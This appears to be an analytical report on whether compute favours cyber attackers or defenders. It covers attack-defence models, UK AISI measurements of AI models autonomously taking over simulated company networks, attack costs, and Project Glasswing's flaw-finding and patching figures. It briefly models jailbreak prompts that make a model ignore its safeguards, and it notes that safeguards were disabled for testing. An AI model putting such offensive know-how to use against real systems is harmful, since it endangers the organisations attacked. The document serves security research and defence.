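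If an attacker also searches the code, a quarter as fast as the defenders, it finds one in five new flaws first, which gives it two new zero-days a month. The attacker's share depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, so it still gets two a month if both sides become four times as fast. But each zero-day then lasts less time, because faster defenders find the same flaw sooner. The average duration falls from five months to a little over one, so the number of zero-days the attacker holds at any time falls from 10 to 2.5.

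Even that gain disappears if AI also makes programmers four times as fast and they make mistakes at the same rate. The attacker then gets eight zero-days a month and again holds 10 at a time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) has a similar result for a model in which vulnerabilities wait in a queue until defenders deal with them. If both sides speed up fourfold, vulnerabilities arrive and leave faster, and the number waiting stays the same in the long run. If only the attackers use AI, the number rises substantially. So when flaws keep arriving, the contest becomes more like Bitcoin, where the ratio decides the outcome, except that a defender with a large majority still loses some of the races.

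The number of attackers may also grow while a flaw stays open, as news of it spreads. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this with a queue in which each vulnerability attracts attackers, who then attract others. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than defenders both discover and patch vulnerabilities. Above that threshold, most flaws may still do limited harm, but the few that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits is infinite. Near the threshold, a small increase in the defenders' speed greatly reduces the expected number of exploits.

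AI systems can themselves be attacked, for example with prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, assume that there are N such attacks, that each one still open has at least a probability ε of being found in every round of testing, and that repairs work and last. The chance that at least one attack is still open after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 100 possible attacks and ε at 5 per cent, 185 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of having closed them all. With a million possible attacks, 369 rounds are enough, about twice as many, as long as each open attack still has at least a 5 per cent chance of being found in every round.

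The guarantee is weaker if the list of attacks keeps growing, for instance because developers let a model read longer documents or use more tools. Defenders will eventually block any particular attack, but at every moment another may still work, and an attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan therefore also look at deterrence. In their model, the defender first invests in finding and repairing flaws, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. If the attacker's expected gain is less than the cost of searching, the attacker doesn't search, even though flaws remain.

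### Several layers of defence

Defenders who can't find every flaw can put several obstacles in an attacker's way, such as passwords, firewalls, and alarms that react to unusual behaviour. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University first published a model of such layers in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, supposes that there are n layers, each of which fails to stop an attempt with probability p. A single attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. If attackers make N independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

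L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Suppose that each layer fails 43 per cent of the time, and that the defenders want to keep the risk of a breach to at most 0.1 per cent. Ten layers are enough against about 5 attempts. Each further layer multiplies the number of attempts the defenders can withstand by 1/0.43, or about 2.3, so about 27 layers are enough against 5 million. The defenders can therefore withstand a million times as many attempts with slightly less than three times as many layers. Ten layers would give the same protection if each one failed only about 11 per cent of the time.

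The result assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one is no more likely to get past the next. Real layers often share a weakness. For example, an attacker who steals an administrator's password may be able to switch off several at once. If something like this defeated every layer in one attempt in a million, about five out of 5 million attempts would succeed, however many layers there were. The defender would then gain more from spending on the shared weakness than from adding a 28th layer.

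Lohn also assumes that the attempts are independent, which favours the attackers. Worms and other automated attacks today mostly repeat one technique, so a defence that stops one copy will usually stop them all, and 5 million copies are about as likely to succeed as one. He expects AI to make each attempt different. More compute would then improve attackers' chances of success, which it mostly doesn't do at present.

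Every route into the system also needs the same number of layers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes breaches as an "OR of ANDs". An attacker has to get past every obstacle on a route, but needs only one route. If most routes have 27 layers and a forgotten server has two, an attacker who finds the server succeeds in about 18 per cent of attempts. Lohn notes that an exposed web service may have only a few defences in front of it, and that extra layers annoy users and slow down their work. Compute may help defenders monitor more layers, or use more sensitive alarms because AI can check the false ones, but it doesn't make users more willing to put up with extra layers.

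Layers can also work by slowing attackers down until someone notices them. An attacker's chance of getting past a given number of layers unnoticed then depends on the defenders' rate of detection multiplied by the time the attacker needs for each layer. If this product is one, about two in a billion attempts get past 20 layers unnoticed. If it falls to a half, because the attacker becomes twice as fast and the defenders don't, about one in 22,000 do. If both sides speed up equally, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more attempts in the same time. Only about 14 more layers would offset a millionfold speed-up on both sides. Defenders can also slow things down on purpose, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often choose to go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

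Lohn also considers an attacker who, after getting past a layer once, can always get past it again. If each layer fails with probability p, this attacker needs about n(1 − p)/p attempts to get past all n layers. With 27 layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time, that is about 36 attempts, compared with about 8 billion on average for an attacker who starts over each time. Layers can only delay an attacker who learns, so the defence depends on catching the attacker before they get past the last layer.

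Defenders can do well even with a 5 per cent chance of catching the attacker at each attempt. In Lohn's example, there are 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the chance that at least one of 100,000 separate attackers gets through undetected is under 5 per cent. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer, or the rate of detection cuts that chance to about one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers only doubles it.

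This version also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because Lohn thinks they would be afraid of defenders listening in, and that defenders who catch an attacker repair every layer the attacker had broken. The second assumption is more important. If defenders throw the attacker out but leave the layers broken, the attacker can come back and continue from the same place, and needs fewer than 300 attempts in total, however many the defenders detect. Lohn also leaves out a benefit to defenders, which is that repairs after one attack keep out other attackers who had found the same weakness.

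### What more compute is worth in each model

The models differ most clearly in what happens when both sides get more compute. The table is based on the assumption that doubling a side's compute doubles its mining power, the number of flaws it finds, or the number of attempts it makes. For a defender with layers, the much more modest assumption is that doubling compute adds one layer.

| Model and starting point | At the start | Defenders double | Both sides double |
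|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto: attacker has 30% of the power and is six blocks behind | 0.6% chance of catching up | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe: 100 flaws, 10 units of effort each | 9 zero-days | 8 | 16 |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe: 100 flaws, 50 units of effort each | 25 zero-days | 0 | 0 |
| Lohn: 10 layers that each fail 43% of the time, 5 attempts | 0.11% chance of a breach | 0.05% | 0.09% |

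In Bitcoin, extra computing power always helps the honest miners, and it cuts the risk of a successful attack by the most percentage points when the two sides are nearly equal. If honest miners already have a large majority, more computing power mainly lets merchants wait for fewer blocks before accepting a payment.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, each extra unit of the defender's effort reduces the expected number of zero-days by the same amount until no flaws are left to find. But some attackers need only one zero-day. If such an attacker puts in 50 units of effort, raising the defender's effort from 50 to 90 units cuts the expected number from 25 to 5, but the attacker is still almost certain to have at least one. When the defender puts in 98 units, that chance is about 75 per cent, and at 100 it is zero. Nearly all of the protection against such an attacker comes from the last few units,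 which defenders can't reach if programmers keep adding flaws.

If both sides double their compute, a layered defence lowers the risk as long as the defender adds an independent layer that fails less than half the time. The attackers' doubling multiplies the risk by about two, and the new layer multiplies it by p, the probability that the layer fails. A defender who can add such a layer with each doubling therefore doesn't need a majority of the compute, but a defender whose new layers share the weaknesses of the old ones gains almost nothing from even a large majority.

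Of these models, only Nakamoto's is really about chips. The others start from flaws found, attempts made or layers built, so applying them to compute requires knowing how much of each a chip can produce. That number can change the result completely. If doubling the defender's chips finds only a tenth more flaws, the defender in the third row of the table goes from 50 units of effort to 55, not 100, and the attacker still has 22.5 zero-days instead of none.

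## How much attack capability computing power buys

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published measurements of how well AI models attack computer systems when given different numbers of tokens. Its shorter tasks ask a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated company networks that the model has to take over from start to finish.

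### Diminishing returns from longer runs

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely made a model much better at hacking. It would lose track of its progress or fail to recover from a mistake, then use up its remaining tokens without getting any closer to a solution. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, each ran some of their private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Since a model can't process that much text at once, both gave the models a way to condense the record of their earlier work.

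The newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow, and the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Overall, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeds at a rate s₀ with T₀ tokens and gains b points per doubling, its success rate with T tokens is

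s(T) = s₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

This means a side needs far more compute than its opponent to gain a large advantage. In AISI's example, a side's success rate is about 11 percentage points higher than its opponent's if it uses four times as many tokens per attempt, and about 32 points higher if it uses sixty times as many. Weakening an attacker also takes large cuts to its compute. Cutting its budget by 90 per cent, from 50 million tokens to 5 million, would lower its success rate from 30 per cent to 12.

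But an attacker with 50 million tokens could also make 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 per cent, which is much higher than for one long attempt. However, an average of 5 per cent could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen. In that case, 25 short attempts at one of those nineteen would all fail, and the attacker would need a longer attempt or a better model. The tasks that models solved only with more than 10 million tokens suggest that some targets are like this.

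Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if two of ten $10 attempts succeed, the cost per success is $50. When the budget per attempt is very small, cost per success is high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

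In the example above, if every attempt uses its whole budget, a success takes 40 million tokens with a budget of 2 million per attempt, about 39 million with a budget of 4 million, and 167 million with a budget of 50 million. An attacker who will accept any victim should therefore give up early and move on to the next, but one who wants to break into a particular ministry may need to make the long attempts.

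The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and the pattern may not extend beyond hacking. AISI mentions results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which suggest that large token budgets don't keep helping on every software engineering task. If so, extra tokens might help attackers find a way in more than they help defenders write repairs.

### "The Last Ones" and a harder network

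AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. The steps are largely sequential, according to TechInformed, so a model that gets stuck on one usually can't reach the later ones.

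In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. Anthropic, its developer, had given it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range within weeks. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, AISI published two studies of Chinese open-weight models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and, with its American counterpart CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

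| Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs finished | Average steps out of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Early May | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – | Axios |
| Mid-May | GPT-5.5, tested again | 3 of 10 | – | AISI |
| Mid-May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | AISI |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 11 | UK AISI and CAISI |
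| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| July | Best closed-weight models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar results. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the April results don't show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. The rise over the year is clearer, because several models contributed to it and the average number of steps rose too.

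Kimi K3's single success matters because its developer, Moonshot, later released the weights, so an attacker can run the model privately and try again. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, calculates that a model with a one in ten chance of finishing each run would have about a 65 per cent chance of finishing at least once in ten runs, if the runs are independent and the network stays the same.

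A real network might change between attempts, because someone might notice the first one. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI built in a route to the end. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

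AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

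Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-run company network in some ways. It has automated controls but no security team, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit this kind of help, so the results apply most directly to an attacker who can bypass those safeguards.

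Two tests provide a little evidence on what difference active defenders would make. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on three sets of tasks and found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at almost everything, but the two models were practically level in the category it calls evasion, at 52 and 51 per cent (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In July, AISI let a model attack a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. Crosley reports that the model found a five-step way in for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alarm system missed all of its activity, and a more advanced one recognised some of it as abnormal. Watchful defenders may have a real chance of interrupting such an attack, but neither test measured how often they would.

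### More tokens or a better model

AISI's April report started an argument about whether compute or model quality matters more. Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that defenders can secure a system only by spending more tokens finding its weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. He compared this to cryptocurrencies' proof of work because the side that pays more wins.

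Breunig argues that cheaper tokens wouldn't remove the burden on defenders, because attackers would pay less too. How much defenders have to spend depends on how much a break-in is worth. If attackers expect to earn $100,000 from a flaw, for example, they can afford to spend up to that much looking for it, and defenders have to spend more. He expects this to favour widely used open-source software, since many companies can share the cost of securing it, though he adds that attackers will also spend more on such a valuable target.

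Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough attempts will solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a model that can't understand a flaw won't find it however many times it runs. Each run may explore the code differently, but repeated runs eventually exhaust the meaningfully different ways to do so, and the model's intelligence becomes the limit. He concluded that "better models, and faster access to such models, will win".

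His example was a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that exists only because several small errors combine. He reports that when he tried weaker models on it, they sometimes named one of the errors, apparently by guessing, but never worked out how the errors combined. Somewhat stronger models guessed less and so were less likely to report any problem at all. This was an informal test of a single flaw, but AISI and Irregular have results on many more tasks.

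Several results support Sanfilippo. On "The Last Ones", older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, however many more tokens they get, according to a chart described by The Decoder. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with tokens left. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the model often completed the early stages of an attack but never carried one through. AISI can't tell whether such a model lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The distinction makes little difference to an attacker, because more tokens don't fix either problem.

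Better models also do much more with the same number of tokens. The length of a task can be measured by how long it would take a human expert. By that measure, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to AISI.

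The evidence closest to Sanfilippo's own example is Irregular's test of AI models on 226 challenges, which it built from real software and devices without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

Breunig is right that tokens still matter to anyone who has a leading model. On "The Last Ones", the best models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would have gone further with more. But he went too far in writing that they showed no sign of diminishing returns. The chart that The Decoder describes has a logarithmic scale for tokens, where equal distances multiply the budget by the same factor, so a steadily climbing line means that each further step takes more tokens than the one before.

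The two men are describing different parts of the same curve. Weak models reach their limit early, and then only a better model helps, as Sanfilippo expects. Nobody has yet found the limit of the strongest models on this range, so an attacker with one of those models can still gain by using more compute. Newer models also benefit most from large compute budgets, which makes compute more valuable to whoever has the best model.

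These tests measure only attacks, so they don't show whether defenders are safe once they outspend the attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for flaws, outspending the attacker is enough if both sides find flaws in the same order, but not if they search independently.

If, as Sanfilippo argues, a model can find only a limited set of flaws in a program, a defender can run it until it finds nothing new and fix everything it found. An attacker with the same model then gains nothing by searching further, even with a hundred times the defender's compute. This protection lasts only until the code changes or a better model comes out, and a defender whose model is worse than the attacker's can't get it, however much compute it has. If Sanfilippo is right, Zuckerberg's condition that everyone has models of a similar generation protects people more than his condition that defenders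 have most of the compute.

### What an attack costs

Breunig put the price of one Mythos Preview run on "The Last Ones" at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten runs. Three months later, AISI reported that a run of the same length, 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Part of the difference is that Mythos Preview was more expensive. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the prices for Opus. But Crosley worked out that the main reason is that Breunig priced all 100 million tokens as if the model had written them. In a long attack, a model writes relatively little and mostly rereads the record of what it has already done. Developers charge much less for text that their systems have recently processed. OpenAI, for instance, takes 90 per cent off the usual reading price (Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026)).

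AISI hasn't said how its tokens divide up, but an invented split with the same discount comes close to its figure.

| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Cost with Opus | Cost with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model rereads | 98 | $49 | $245 |
| Text it reads for the first time | 1 | $5 | $25 |
| Text it writes | 1 | $25 | $125 |
| Total | 100 | $79 | $395 |

Crosley also estimates that a Mythos Preview run costs a few hundred dollars, multiplying AISI's $85 by five to get $425. Breunig's estimate was therefore probably about 30 times too high. At $425 a run, each success would cost about $1,400 if three of ten runs succeeded, and about $700 if six did. These figures are rough because AISI didn't publish a price for any run that finished "The Last Ones", and the Opus models it priced never finished it.

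Cost figures for successful attacks on the harder range, Zero Energy, became available in December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at a median cost of $168, and its fastest run cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months older, cost $429 and took almost three times as long, so an attacker using it would have to spend about two and a half times as much for the same result. Nobody knows how much an attacker using GPT-5.6 Sol would have to spend.

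Comparing what two sides spend can be misleading if they use different models. At list prices, 100 million tokens from the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, about a seventieth of the price of Opus. But on "The Last Ones" it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was released. On easier tasks, which both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

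At these prices, a shortage of compute won't protect an individual, poorly defended network from a criminal group that has a good enough model. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have so far relied on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees was fairly safe because expert hackers were few and had more valuable targets. If a model can do the experts' work for a few hundred dollars, attackers can afford to attack the small company too.

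Compute limits how many companies an attacker can target, since ten thousand attacks at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million. Halving an attacker's compute would halve the number of companies it could target, but in AISI's example it would lower a single attack's chance of success by only about five percentage points.

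## What computing power buys defenders in software and biology

An attacker can stop searching after finding one flaw that works. A defender who finds the same flaw still has to confirm it, write a fix, test it, release it and get people to install it. Extra computing power greatly speeds up the search and helps with confirming and fixing flaws, but it does little to get fixes installed.

The other steps in fixing a flaw limit how much a defender gains from a faster search. Suppose it takes 60 days to find a flaw, 5 to confirm it, 15 to write and test a repair, and 40 to get the repair installed, for a total of 120 days. A search ten times as fast cuts the total to 66 days. Making the search another hundred times faster saves less than six more days, because the other steps still take 60.

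### Project Glasswing

The largest real test so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026 so that selected defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview before models like it became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the project in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications.

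Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software. At the model's list price, $100 million would cover 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. The project therefore began with up to 25 times as much money for compute as for the people handling the results. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, partly for patching, but the news site TNW (2026) reported that this money also came as credits.

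In May, the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, and that several were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That number comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

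Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to each finding.

| Open-source findings by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
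| Patched | 629 |

The people who maintain open-source programs, often volunteers, had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and fewer than 2 per cent of all the flaws the models had found. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, about one in seven. Anthropic said then that most reports were still recent, that its count probably missed some repairs, and that maintainers were overloaded. It has sent many more reports since May, so the share may still rise.

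Others are less patient with the pace of repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's higher figure includes repairs that maintainers released without a public notice, which may explain part of the difference. In June, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had already found it odd that so few flaws were patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It instead publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the record.

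Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a defender fixes every flaw it finds, and slow patching changes the results greatly. Under that assumption, with 100 flaws and 50 units of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 25 zero-days. If the defender finds 50 flaws but fixes only one in eight, it removes about six, and the attacker can exploit 47 of the 50 it finds. Some of these are not strictly zero-days, because the defender knows about them, but they work just as well. A defender who fixed everything it found would get nearly the same protection from about six units of effort as this one gets from 50.

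### Searching and checking

Searching for software flaws was already cheap before Mythos Preview. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the finalists' systems together found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. At that price, Anthropic's $100 million would pay for about 650,000 tasks, although the contestants used weaker models than Mythos Preview.

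Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. Running those tools for longer would probably not have helped, which supports Sanfilippo's view that improving the searcher matters more than searching for longer.

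Checking the findings is much slower. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. On 8 October it had over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the models had added almost 9,000 more, and the reviewers had checked roughly 400 more. At that rate they would need about five years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing else.

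Compute can take over part of this work. A model can write a small program that triggers the flaw, which shows that the flaw is real. It has more trouble judging whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, because that depends on how people run the software. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, learned this in November. They had signed up for a service that, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, sends reports to willing projects without waiting for human review.

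OSS-Scanner sent curl's maintainers 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

Anthropic's outside reviewers confirm 94 per cent of the findings they check, compared with 11 per cent for curl, but the two groups counted different things. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the reviewers' figure includes flaws that others have already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The reviewers also check the most serious findings first, whereas Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low in severity. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what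 counts as a vulnerability. If ordinary bugs count too, 41 of the 45 curl reports (91 per cent) were right, so the models are good at finding mistakes but much worse at identifying which ones matter.

Somebody has to make that distinction, and in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said that assessing a report takes hours to days, with good reports taking longer than bad ones. At half a working day each, 45 reports would keep one person busy for more than four weeks. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), Wolf and Cochran describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft sorted thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six projects before contacting anyone.

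Long delays also waste search effort. VulnCheck found that findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Stenberg sees duplicates too, because several people run the same tools on the same code. This is some evidence that AI searchers overlap more than human ones did, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected. This overlap helps defenders only if they fix what they find. Otherwise, an attacker with a similar model is likely to find the same unpatched flaws.

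### Writing and testing repairs

Computers can write many of the repairs. The systems in DARPA's final took 45 minutes on average to write one. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from all of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the companies fixing their own code. They have paid staff to do it, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to wait for a volunteer.

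Volunteers can take a long time to get to a report. In May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once he and his colleagues have confirmed a flaw, so most of the two weeks is probably spent understanding the report and waiting for someone to have time for it. Thirteen days after curl received the 45 reports, eleven of the bugs still had no fix. A few of the patches that came with the reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the repair.

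A bad repair can be worse than none, because it may break the program or create a new vulnerability. The security companies 1Password and Veracode have both shown that patches written by AI can introduce new risks, according to The Hacker News. More compute helps if it is used to run more tests, but tests only catch the failures that somebody thought to check for. Anthropic still requires a person to approve every patch in the scanning work it announced in August, TNW reports.

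AI has also added to the maintainers' work in less useful ways. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that poor AI-written submissions accumulate most on large projects, whose maintainers now name burnout as their main concern. curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026, after a flood of invented ones. Reports have since improved, but Stenberg describes them as easy to generate and hard to process. Spending a million dollars on more searching may therefore protect people less than spending it on maintainers' wages.

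### Getting repairs installed

Releasing a repair to open-source software reveals where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such clues into working attacks. He thinks the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until the repair is ready protects users less than it did, and that projects therefore have to release repairs faster. At this stage extra compute mostly helps attackers, because it speeds up building an attack but not installing the repair, which may require a hospital, for example, to restart its servers.

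OpenAI's technology helped to find two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 per cent of websites. The flaws let an attacker take over a server. A small number of volunteers maintain PHP in their free time (Quintin, 2026, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*). They warned users on 20 October 2026 and released the repairs the next day. By then attacks had begun (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). The security company watchTowr saw people testing attack tools they had written with AI, though none had succeeded yet (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*).

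The repair was ready within a day of the warning, but millions of site owners still had to install it. The project no longer updates PHP 8.1 or older, and moving a site to a newer version can break its code. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took their websites offline instead. The internet company Cloudflare protected its customers better by filtering out traffic that tried to use the flaws. Such a filter protects many sites at once without their owners doing anything, and it may be the closest defenders have to a way around slow installation.

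In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that rely on old software, have few security staff and routinely install patches late. What Irregular calls attacker scarcity has protected many of them, so spending little on security could be a sensible choice. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection and to let attackers exploit new flaws sooner after they become known. A company that takes 60 days to install patches can't simply aim for the 20 days that a faster company takes today, because 20 days may be too slow by the time it gets there.

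Their argument also weakens the most hopeful forecasts for defence, such as predictions that software will come with a mathematical proof of its safety. A few rich companies might get such software, but a small manufacturer with a 15-year-old accounting system won't, and extra compute won't help it unless somebody replaces the system.

So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that Glasswing found. VulnCheck knows of 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic's work uncovered, and it knows of attacks using only two. Perhaps most of the flaws were never very useful to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or maintainers patched the dangerous ones in time. The count also can't include flaws that are still secret.

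### Covering everything or choosing one spot

In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues more generally that compute may favour attackers. He argues that as the best AI needs more inference, its cost burdens defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to cover every part of their systems while attackers can concentrate on one.

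Suppose a company has 1,000 pieces of software, 20 of which contain a serious flaw, and nobody knows which. If a thorough search costs $150 per piece, the company can check everything for $150,000. An attacker who checks pieces in random order and stops at the first flaw checks about 48 on average, for roughly $7,000. If a better model finds flaws that the old one missed but costs $1,500 per piece, the company needs $1.5 million and the attacker about $72,000. The ratio between the two costs is the same, but a company with $300,000 to spend could check everything with the old model and can check only a fifth of it with the new one.

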